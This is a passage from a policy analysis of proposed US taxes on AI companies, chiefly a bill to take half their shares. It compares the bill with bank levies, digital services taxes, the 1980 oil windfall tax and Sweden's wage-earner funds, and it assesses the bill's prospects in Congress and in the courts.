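Banks might also shrink in December for ordinary reasons, since some of their customers close their books then. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, tried to identify how much of the decline the scoring rules cause. According to Central Banking's *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank 'window dressing'*, the committee puts that share at around half.

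*Is window dressing by banks systemically important?* reports that some EU banks shrank enough to reduce their capital surcharge or avoid being classified as systemically important. They mainly cut their derivatives and their dealings with other financial institutions, and the banks with the least capital to spare cut the most. The obvious remedy is to use averages over the year instead of figures from one day, and the Basel Committee has proposed reforms.

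Some thresholds in the AI proposals would be easier to avoid this way than others. The white paper behind Wyden's tax proposes a minimum charge on operators with more than $25 billion of data-center assets. If the law measured those assets only at year-end, a company could avoid the charge by selling a data center to a lender in December and buying it back in January. S. 4825 counts receipts over the whole year, so a temporary sale like this wouldn't work, but its notch gives companies a much stronger reason to stay below the threshold than banks have.

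### Digital services taxes

A digital services tax takes a percentage of the revenue that large online companies earn from users in a country. France charges 3 percent to companies with more than €25 million in French revenue and €750 million worldwide, according to *Trump threatens 100% tariffs on any country imposing digital services taxes* (Jacobs, 2026). French lawmakers have proposed doubling the rate. The UK charges 2 percent on revenue from social media, search engines and online marketplaces.

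A digital services tax can be simple to collect. Britain's National Audit Office found that 18 corporate groups paid £358 million in the first year of the UK's tax, 30 percent more than the government had forecast, and that five of them paid about 90 percent of it. A company that loses money on these services in the UK can choose a different calculation and owe nothing. If Congress copied that rule for a tax on AI revenue, the leading labs might pay nothing for years.

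Several companies announced that they would pass the tax on. In August 2019, Amazon told its French sellers that it would raise their fees by 3 percent because of the tax, according to Tax Notes' *Amazon Hikes Seller Fees in Wake of French Digital Tax* (2019). The fee on a €100 sale, if set at 15 percent, would rise from €15 to €15.45, which almost exactly covers the tax. Tax Foundation's *Who Will Ultimately Pay the UK Digital Services Tax?* reports that Amazon raised its British fees by 2 percent the next year. American Experiment's *Economic theory tells us why we should not be surprised* reports that Google added a charge for advertisers of 2 percent in the UK and 5 percent in Austria and Turkey, and that Apple changed its App Store fees in four countries.

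These announcements don't show whether fees would have risen anyway, or whether sellers raised their own prices. Langenmayr and Muddasani (2026) studied both questions in *Navigating the Amazon*. They found that in most countries Amazon raised its fees by roughly the amount of the tax, and that sellers largely passed the increase on to consumers. In an earlier version, Muddasani and Langenmayr (2025) found that Amazon passed on only about half of the tax on average. Both results could be true if Amazon passed on all of the tax in most countries and little in the rest. Both versions conclude that large digital companies bear only a small part of the tax, but that conclusion doesn't fit the earlier finding that Amazon absorbed about half.

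EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* sets out the opposite argument, that platforms with market power bear most of the tax themselves. This reasoning works best for a company that can serve one more customer at no cost, because a revenue tax then leaves its most profitable price unchanged, as a share tax does. But AI developers pay for computing every time they answer a customer. A developer that spends $10 on computing for a customer and charges just enough to cover it would have to charge about $10.31 after a 3 percent tax.

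Limited capacity could also raise prices. *Global spillovers of taxation in the online advertising market*, a study of Facebook, found that changes in the company's corporate tax rate had a sizeable effect on advertising prices. Users will tolerate only so many ads, so in the study's model Facebook shows fewer from advertisers in countries where it pays more tax. An AI developer short of chips could similarly serve customers in low-tax countries first.

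Most companies paying digital services taxes are American, and the US government has treated the taxes as a trade dispute. In 2020, the US Trade Representative investigated countries that had adopted or were considering them, according to WCBI's *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax* (2026). Canada dropped its tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks. In June 2026, Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on all goods from any country that imposed such a tax and said the tariff would override existing trade deals. President Macron refused to give up the French tax.

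Trump seems not to have fully carried out his threat of 100 percent tariffs on countries that impose digital services taxes. Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court had already struck down his main tariffs in February. That left him with narrower trade laws. In November, the Trade Representative used one of those laws to propose tariffs of up to 15 percent on EU goods, but National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) says the grounds were excess manufacturing capacity, not digital taxes.

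A US tax on American AI companies would not provoke this reaction, but a foreign tax might. Under the token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose, Argentina would tax American developers on sales to Argentine customers, much as France taxes Amazon. France could in turn object to a US tax if S. 4825 covered foreign labs and the United States took half of a French company.

### The windfall tax on oil

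In April 1980, while President Carter was removing price controls from American oil, Congress passed a crude oil windfall profit tax. *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s*, a Congressional Research Service report, explains that the tax was an excise despite its name. Producers owed a percentage of the gap between the market price and a base price that the law set. Large companies paid 70 percent of that gap on oil from most older wells. At 1980's average world price of $32.37 a barrel and a base price of $12.81, the tax on that oil came to about $13.69 a barrel. By 1988, the world price had fallen to $13.25, while adjustments for inflation had raised the base price to $19.54, so producers owed no tax.

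Forecasters had expected oil prices to keep rising, and some had predicted $50 to $60 a barrel or more by 1985. The tax raised far less revenue than projected.

| Fiscal year | Projected revenue | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | $5.2 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 1982 | $32.3 billion | $22.0 billion |
| 1984 | $37.1 billion | $8.1 billion |
| 1987 | $52.5 billion | $15 million |
| 1980–1990 | $393 billion | $80 billion |

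The government kept even less than $80 billion because companies could deduct the tax from their taxable income, which cost the Treasury about $37 billion, and some of the tax fell on oil from federal land. The net gain was about $38 billion, or 17 percent of the $223 billion forecast. The report's summary gives the net forecast as $175 billion, but $223 billion is closer to the $227.3 billion target in the law.

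An AI tax would lose less revenue to deductions, because the corporate tax rate is now 21 percent, down from 46 percent for most of those years. But its revenue could be just as hard to forecast. A windfall tax on AI would depend on profits that the leading labs haven't made yet, and Sanders's $7 trillion fund depends on share prices.

The tax also reduced oil production. The Congressional Research Service calculated the loss between 1980 and 1986 under different assumptions about how strongly producers respond to the after-tax price. The loss was 1.2 percent of domestic production if a 10 percent lower price reduces output by 2 percent, and 4.8 percent if it reduces output by 8 percent. The report's summary gives an upper figure of 8.0 percent, which doesn't match the report's table for the whole period.

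Later research supports the lower part of that range. Rao (2018), in *Taxes and US Oil Production*, used records from individual California wells and found that a 10 percent drop in the after-tax price reduced output by about 3 to 4 percent. At that rate, the tax would have reduced national production by about 2 percent. Companies shut down few wells and mostly pumped more slowly. This supports the argument in The American Prospect's *Jimmy Carter's Oil Windfall Profit Tax* that a company will keep producing oil it had expected to sell profitably at a much lower price. But Rao studied existing wells, so the estimate may miss oil that the tax discouraged companies from looking for.

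Oil producers couldn't pass the tax on to refiners, who could buy imported oil at the world price. Domestic production fell by an amount equal to 3 to 13 percent of oil imports, and the country imported more. A tax on American data centers could have a similar effect if customers could easily buy computing from abroad.

Congress tried to protect investment by taxing newly discovered oil at 22.5 percent instead of 70 percent, because higher prices could still encourage companies to look for more oil. S. 4825 does not make a similar distinction between old and new companies.

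The separate rates made the tax hard to run. About a million people and businesses counted as oil producers, and a government audit called it "perhaps the largest and most complex tax ever levied on a U.S. industry." Congress repealed it in 1988, when it was raising almost nothing but companies still had to file the paperwork. The Congressional Research Service doubts that Congress would have repealed the tax if it had still been raising significant money.

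### Sweden's wage-earner funds

In 1976, the congress of LO, Sweden's blue-collar union confederation, endorsed a plan by one of its economists, Rudolf Meidner. Every year, larger companies would issue new shares worth 20 percent of their profits to funds representing employees. Pontusson, in *Radicalization and Retreat in Swedish Social Democracy*, calls this a "slow yet inexorable transfer of ownership."

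How slow it would have been depends on the company's profits. After *n* years, the fraction still in private hands would be

*1 / (1 + 0.2r)ⁿ*

where *r* is yearly profit divided by the company's value. At a 10 percent profit, the company would issue new shares worth 2 percent of its value each year, and the funds would own half of it after 35 years. At 20 percent, it would take about 18 years. S. 4825 would take half within months. Meidner's plan would also have taken nothing from a company without profits, so OpenAI would owe no shares under it today.

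Sweden never tried the plan. In 1983 the Social Democrats instead passed a law that created five regional funds, which bought shares with money from a tax on profits and wages. nordics.info's *Wage earner funds in Sweden, 1960s & 70s* reports that the funds could receive no more than 17.5 billion kronor in total, and that none could own more than 8 percent of any company. Each year they paid a 3 percent return into the pension system. The funds were closer to Korinek and Lockwood's advice for a public fund than to S. 4825, because existing shareholders could choose whether to sell.

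Researchers disagree slightly on how well the funds invested. Pontusson and Kuruvilla (1992), in *Swedish wage-earner funds*, concluded that the funds generally met the law's financial objectives, while Westerberg, in *From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists*, finds that the funds fell a little short. Westerberg blames inexperienced boards, limited investment opportunities and a hostile business community. The commission in S. 4825 could face inexperienced boards and business hostility on a larger scale, because it might need hundreds of directors for companies whose owners had just lost half their shares.

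According to Pontusson and Kuruvilla, the funds gave workers little influence over companies. But the funds held only small stakes, so their record is weak evidence of what a shareholder with half the votes could do.

Tens of thousands of people marched against even the weaker version in Stockholm in October 1983. It was a bitter issue in the 1985 election, though the Social Democrats won. A center-right government took office in 1991 and abolished the funds, and much of the money went to research foundations and public venture capital. The funds had not sent Swedes a yearly check, so few would have noticed a personal loss. A fund that paid every American $1,000 a year would probably be harder to abolish, at least if Congress kept making the payments.

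### Which cases are closest to AI

No tax described here fell mainly on young, fast-growing companies that were losing money and relying on investors. The ranking below orders the cases by how closely the affected companies resemble the leading AI labs.

| Rank | Case | Companies affected | Could a loss-making company owe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Digital services taxes | A few large technology companies, many of them still growing quickly | Yes in France, avoidable in the UK |
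| 2 | Capital surcharges | About 30 large, established banks | Yes, as a capital requirement |
| 3 | European bank levies | Many banks, though some countries exempted small ones | Yes |
| 4 | Sweden's funds as enacted | Companies across the economy | Only the part on wages |
| 5 | Oil windfall tax | About a million producers, large and small | No, the tax could not exceed 90 percent of the profit on a barrel |

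Digital services taxes are the best guide to a cash tax on AI revenue. They suggest that a government could collect the tax from a few companies without much trouble, and that customers would pay a large part of it. AI labs might bear more of the tax than Amazon did, since they compete with free models.

These comparisons would rank differently for other AI taxes. European bank levies are more useful for judging a tax on training compute, since both are meant to make a risky activity more expensive. The oil tax is the most useful comparison for a tax on AI profits because it shows how far revenue can fall below a forecast.

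S. 4825 most resembles Meidner's original plan, which never took effect. Sweden's experience therefore can't show whether investors would keep funding AI labs that had to give the government half their shares.

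## Could such a tax pass Congress and survive in court?

The Senate sent S. 4825 to its Finance Committee on June 18, the day Bernie Sanders introduced it. Senate records from mid-August listed him as the only sponsor, and the bill does not appear to have had a hearing or vote. It will die when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Sanders does not appear to have announced whether he will reintroduce it.

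### A Democratic Congress and a Republican president

In June, Mollenkamp thought the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress (*Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*). Republicans lost both chambers in November. The Democrats' new majorities are 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

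President Trump can veto a tax. Overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to reach that. Trump has said he likes the idea of a public stake in AI, but Bearer-Friend and Polcz report that he and Sam Altman have been working on a voluntary version.

Ron Wyden, who is due to chair the Finance Committee, has drafted his own cash tax on data centers' revenue. Mayer Brown expects members to reintroduce the data-center tax proposals early in the new Congress. The firm thinks none of them is likely to pass alone, but that Congress could attach one to a must-pass bill. The highway program, for example, needs more than $100 billion in new revenue. Representative Andrea Salinas's electricity tax would supply $17.6 billion of that over ten years, by her estimate.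 Tax breaks for tips and overtime expire at the end of 2028, and Trump wants to extend them, so Democrats could offer an extension in exchange for his signature. S. 4825 is a poor fit for such a deal because it would collect AI shares, which provide no cash for highways until they produce dividends or are sold.

Democrats don't agree on AI policy either. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a proposed select committee on AI because it would take work from their own committees. The front-runner to lead it, Representative Ted Lieu of California, wants the country to keep building data centers.

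Polls show support for taxing AI in general, but none of those cited here measured support for taking half of a company's shares. In a poll for Project 270 that Ramzanali cites, 64 percent of voters in presidential battleground states backed new taxes on AI and big technology companies. In another, for the progressive group Working Families Power, 69 percent of working-class voters supported taxing "large corporations that replace workers with AI" to fund support for workers, though naming a sympathetic use for the money probably raised the result. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which AI and data centers were a major factor for a majority of voters. In a CBS exit poll that Mayer Brown cites, 76 percent said they would oppose a new data center in their community.

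### What reconciliation would allow

Most bills need 60 senators to end debate, so 56 Democrats would need four Republican votes. Reconciliation limits debate to 20 hours, after which a simple majority is enough. Because a Republican vice president would break ties, the Democrats would need 51 votes and could lose five of their own. Congress starts reconciliation with a budget resolution that instructs committees to change revenue or spending by set amounts. The president must still sign the final bill.

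Under the Byrd rule, a senator can object to any provision of a reconciliation bill that doesn't affect the budget, or whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its policy. Keeping the provision then takes 60 votes. The Senate normally follows its parliamentarian's advice on what counts as incidental.

Sanders lost this argument in 2021, when the parliamentarian advised that his $15 minimum wage didn't qualify, even though the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would add $54 billion to deficits over ten years. Republicans who wanted to end the requirement to have health insurance complied in 2017 by cutting the tax on people without insurance to zero and leaving the requirement itself in the law.

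The tax is the part of S. 4825 with the best chance of passing Congress, because it amends the tax code and the dividends could be worth tens of billions of dollars a year. But budget forecasters mostly count cash, so they might attribute little revenue to the shares themselves. An opponent could also argue that the shares' voting rights matter more than the money, citing a promise from Bernie Sanders's Senate office that the public will be able to slow AI down. Nonvoting shares would weaken that objection.

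The commission would probably lose most of its powers. A small office to manage the shares might count as part of collecting the tax, since somebody has to hold them. But the instructions to elect as many directors as possible and to promote worker welfare, and the clause protecting those directors from lawsuits, look like policy rather than tax collection. The yearly payout is also difficult to include because reconciliation mainly changes automatic spending, and the U.S. Senate bill only authorizes Congress to appropriate the money later. To guarantee the $1,000 payment through reconciliation, Congress would have to write it as an entitlement, like Social Security benefits.

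The forced separation would almost certainly be removed from the bill, because ordering a company to split raises no money. S. 4825 limits the tax to the separated AI business only when a company has to separate. Without that requirement, the tax would apply to the whole of each covered corporation, and Treasury would get half of Google Search and YouTube along with half of Gemini. The drafters would need another way to limit the tax.

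### Excise or direct tax

The Constitution lets Congress impose excises if they follow the same rule throughout the country. Direct taxes, including property taxes, must be apportioned among the states by population, except for income taxes, which the Sixteenth Amendment exempted in 1913. Apportioning the tax in S. 4825 would be impossible. Mississippi, with about 0.9 percent of the population, would have to supply roughly $61 billion of a $7 trillion tax, although it has hardly any AI companies. A court that classified the tax as direct would therefore strike it down.

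The best precedent for Sanders is *Flint v. Stone Tracy Co.* (1911). Congress imposed a 1 percent tax on corporate income above $5,000 in 1909, when an income tax still had to be apportioned. The Supreme Court upheld it as an excise on the privilege of doing business as a corporation, with income determining only how much each company owed.

By the same reasoning, S. 4825 taxes the business of AI and uses shares to measure the amount. Congress also used stock as a measure from 1916 to 1926, when it taxed corporations for doing business at 0.1 percent or less of the fair value of their stock. A company worth $10 billion would have owed at most $10 million, while S. 4825 would take $5 billion. At that rate, a court could reasonably doubt that the company is paying for the privilege of doing business rather than giving up what it owns.

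Sanders's description of the bill as a tax on the companies' stock would also help the challengers. In their original article, Bearer-Friend and Polcz say their own tax could count as an excise but that "in economic effect it is likely to be viewed as a property tax." They add the scope of the apportionment rule is far from certain.

A taxpayer can normally avoid an excise tax by giving up the taxed activity. S. 4825 applies to tax years that began after December 31, 2025, so a company that earned $201 million from AI in 2026 might owe half its shares even if it left the industry before the bill passed. Congress could remove this weakness by counting only receipts from after the bill's enactment.

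*Moore v. United States* (2024) helps Sanders less than he might want. The case concerned a one-time tax on American shareholders of certain foreign companies, based on profits the companies had earned but never paid out. The Court upheld the tax by 7 to 2 because the company in question had real income that Congress could attribute to its owners. It declined to decide whether Congress could tax people's wealth, and four justices wrote that an income tax requires the taxpayer to have realized a gain. Under S. 4825, an unprofitable lab has no income to attribute to its shareholders, and they receive nothing. The exception for income taxes is therefore unlikely to save the bill, which needs to qualify as an excise.

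The tax on later share issues is easier to defend in court, because issuing a share is a transaction. The federal government charged stamp taxes on new stock for much of the 20th century, though at tiny rates.

### Tax or penalty

Congress can use taxes to discourage an activity, but a court may treat an especially harsh tax as a punishment. In 1919, Congress imposed a tax of 10 percent of yearly profits on companies that knowingly employed young children. Drexel Furniture owed $6,312.79 for employing a boy under 14. In *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture* (1922), the Supreme Court struck down the tax as a penalty because a company owed the same percentage whether it had employed one child for a day or 500 for a year, the tax applied only if the company knew the child was underage, and the Labor Department could inspect the company's premises.

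In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), by contrast, the Court upheld the Affordable Care Act's charge on people without health insurance as a tax, even though Congress had called it a penalty. The charge usually cost much less than insurance, people owed it whether or not they knew they were breaking a rule, and the Internal Revenue Service collected it in the ordinary way.

S. 4825 resembles the child labor tax in an important way, because a company just over the threshold would owe half of its shares, just as the largest company would. The Federal Trade Commission's role in the breakups also resembles the Labor Department's inspections under that tax, and the bill's findings include accusations of theft against the industry. But the tax forbids nothing, doesn't depend on what a company knew, and would raise a lot of money. Taxing only receipts above the threshold and writing more neutral findings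 would make it look much less like a punishment.

Whether the charge is a tax or a penalty also matters less than it did in 1922, when the Court did not let Congress regulate child labor directly. Congress could now regulate AI companies under its power over interstate commerce even if the charge were a penalty. But if it were a penalty, the government would lose its main defense against the claim that it was seizing property.

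### Taking shares without paying

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. If that rule applied to S. 4825, Treasury would have to pay market value for its $7 trillion of shares, which would defeat the bill's purpose.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that the rule requiring compensation for takings plainly applies. The post reasons that stock is private property and that taking half of it is still a taking. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court required compensation for a law that forced a landlord to accept a cable box on part of the roof. If the word "tax" were enough to avoid compensation, the government could take over a house and call it a tax payable in land-use rights. The post appeared on June 5, before Sanders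 released the bill's text, but the text does not answer this objection.

A more recent case involved a share close to the bill's. A federal program required raisin growers to turn over part of their crop, 47 percent in one season, and in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) the Court held that this was a taking. The government had argued that the growers could avoid the requirement by selling their grapes for wine. The Court did not accept that people must give up property for permission to sell an ordinary product, so an AI company's freedom to leave the industry might not save S. 4825 either.

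The raisin program wasn't a tax, though, and the Court has said repeatedly that taxes are not takings. Bearer-Friend and Polcz base their defense on this distinction. Polcz helped draft the bill, so they are not neutral, but they have a real precedent. In *Leonard v. Earle* (1929), the Court let Maryland collect 10 percent of oyster packers' empty shells. The state could have demanded the same value in money, and the shells were "ordinary articles of commerce", so taking shells instead made no real difference to the packers. Bearer-Friend and Polcz see corporate stock the same way.

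*Horne* limits how far that precedent goes. The justices distinguished the two cases partly because Maryland's oysters had belonged to the state, while the growers had produced the raisins themselves. The first findings in S. 4825 call AI "a public resource", which would make it more like the oysters. But OpenAI built its models with its own engineers and rented computers, even if it trained them on other people's writing. Another difference is that the packers could choose to pay in money, and S. 4825 doesn't give companies that choice.

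Bearer-Friend and Polcz regard fungibility as the most substantial hurdle. An asset is fungible if one unit is as good as another, like dollar bills. On one reading of the case law, the government is taxing people when it collects fungible assets and taking their property when it demands a specific asset that isn't fungible. No court has decided whether publicly traded stock counts as fungible. A Class A share of Anthropic is nearly as good as cash because anyone can sell it on the Nasdaq. A copy of the company's Class T share would be very unlike cash because it elects directors and pays nothing.

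They also argue that new shares only dilute the old ones, since every shareholder keeps the same number. This might persuade a court that the government hasn't seized any particular property, though a founder may still see losing half the value and half the votes as a seizure. Even if dilution isn't an outright seizure, a court could still weigh the size of that loss and the owners' expectations.

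S. 4825 also resembles a tax because it applies a general rule to a whole class of companies and its proceeds would serve the whole public. If a court accepted the tax label and thought Congress could impose a cash tax of 50 percent of a company's value, *Leonard* suggests that Congress could take shares instead. But Congress has never imposed such a tax, and the present Court would probably be reluctant to approve one that also gave the government control. The takings claim looks like the most serious threat to the bill.

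Congress could improve the tax's chances by setting it in dollars and letting each company choose to pay in cash or nonvoting shares. But that would bring back the valuation disputes that payment in shares was supposed to avoid. Courts could also then apply *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that a county could seize a home to collect unpaid taxes but couldn't keep more than the owner owed.

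### Commissioners the president can fire

The Supreme Court changed the law on independent agencies 11 days after Sanders introduced his bill, S. 4825. The bill protects its commissioners from removal in the same words that once protected members of the Federal Trade Commission. Trump fired two of those members in March 2025 without giving any of the reasons the law allowed. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) explains that the Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that he could do so. The Court left room for removal protection only at an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power".

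Courts would probably strike down the AI commission's protection from removal, though supporters could argue that it would only vote shares, as a pension fund does. An agency exercises executive power whenever it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties", according to a passage from *Slaughter* quoted in Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in a related case and reproduced by Talking Points Memo. The commission would use its votes to pursue five goals chosen by Congress, at companies that had no choice about their new owner.

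The related case, *Trump v. Cook*, let a Federal Reserve governor keep her job for now. The 5-to-4 decision only denied the government's request for a stay (DLA Piper, 2026). Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey's Executor Overturned* (2026) calls the Federal Reserve "perhaps even a unique exception". According to Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026), the exception rests on a historical tradition of independent monetary policy. The AI commission would not set monetary policy and has no comparable history.

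A court would probably strike down only the limit on removing commissioners and leave the rest of the commission in place, as the Supreme Court did with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2020. The president could then fire commissioners until the remaining ones voted as he wished at every large AI company. The Volokh Conspiracy asks whether Sanders's supporters want someone like Trump to control the industry, and after *Slaughter* they would have to assume that this could happen. A law requiring the fund to copy the other shareholders' votes would leave a president much less to control, but it would also take away the public's say.

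The congressional lists are a separate problem because the Constitution gives the president the power to nominate federal officers. Congress can set qualifications as long as they leave the president a real choice, but S. 4825 sets no minimum length for a list. If the Senate majority leader submitted one name for chair, the president would have 30 days to nominate that person, so Congress would in effect have chosen the chair.

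Congress used similar lists in 2016 for the board that oversees Puerto Rico's finances. The Supreme Court upheld the board's appointments in 2020, but only because the members' duties were mainly local, and the AI commission's would not be. The challengers had objected that the Senate did not confirm the members. S. 4825 would require Senate confirmation, but the use of lists remains largely untested in court. Congress could reduce the risk by making the lists advisory.

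### Getting the case to court

An AI company might have to hand over its shares before a judge considered any of these arguments. The Anti-Injunction Act of 1867 generally stops taxpayers from suing to block a tax, so they have to pay first and then sue for a refund. A refund is an adequate remedy when the tax is paid in cash, but by the time a company won back its shares, the commission could have replaced the board and approved irreversible decisions.

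The new board could also drop the lawsuit. In 2008, the government received nearly 80 percent of the insurer AIG in return for a rescue loan, and a large shareholder, Starr International, sued over the stock. An appeals court dismissed the claim in 2017 because it belonged to AIG, whose board had decided not to sue. If courts treated S. 4825 the same way, private shareholders would depend on the company's directors to sue, and the commission might have chosen those directors.

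Companies could challenge the forced separation in court sooner than the tax, because the separation is a regulation. In *CIC Services v. IRS* (2021), the Supreme Court allowed a company to challenge a reporting rule before breaking it, even though tax penalties backed the rule. A judge who suspended the 90-day deadline might also delay the tax, because the tax's due date depends on the separation. The separation would have a fair chance of surviving. In the 1940s, the Court upheld a law that broke up electricity and gas holding companies, although those companies had years to comply.

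### What cash taxes avoid

A tax paid in cash would avoid most of these disputes.

| Problem with S. 4825 | Cash designs that avoid it |
|---|---|
| May be a direct tax | Taxes on AI revenue, token sales, electricity use or training compute, which are taxes on sales or activities. A tax on profits counts as an income tax |
| May be a penalty | A low rate on each unit, such as 3 percent of revenue or 1 cent per kilowatt-hour |
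| May take property without compensation | Any ordinary tax that companies can pay in money |
| Lists and limits on removal | Any tax that the Internal Revenue Service collects without a new commission |
| Forced separation and board seats may break the Byrd rule | Any tax without such requirements |

Some details could still be challenged in court or in the Senate. Wyden's proposed minimum charge would count part of the cost of a data center's buildings and equipment, so an operator might argue that it is a tax on property. The government could reply that the cost only helps to estimate receipts, much as income measured the tax in *Flint*. A compute tax with lower rates for safer developers might pass the Byrd rule, but attaching a detailed code of safety tests might violate it.

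The highest compute tax considered earlier, $1 billion per 10^26 operations, would make training cost 11 times as much, which would make the tax easier to challenge as a penalty. The government could also defend it as a regulation, since Congress could regulate training directly.

Taxes on the largest AI companies could also raise a free speech question. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink. The first $100,000 of supplies each year was exempt, so only a few large publishers owed anything, and one of them paid about two-thirds of the total. A token tax with a high threshold would similarly single out a few companies that produce text. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's answers count as its developer's speech. A tax on electricity would be easier to defend, particularly if it applied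 to every large data center.

The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports. An export fee on AI chips, one of Ramzanali's 34 options, would be especially vulnerable. The clause refers to "articles", so it may not protect an American developer that sells tokens to customers abroad. A tax based on the customer's location would avoid the question by exempting foreign sales.
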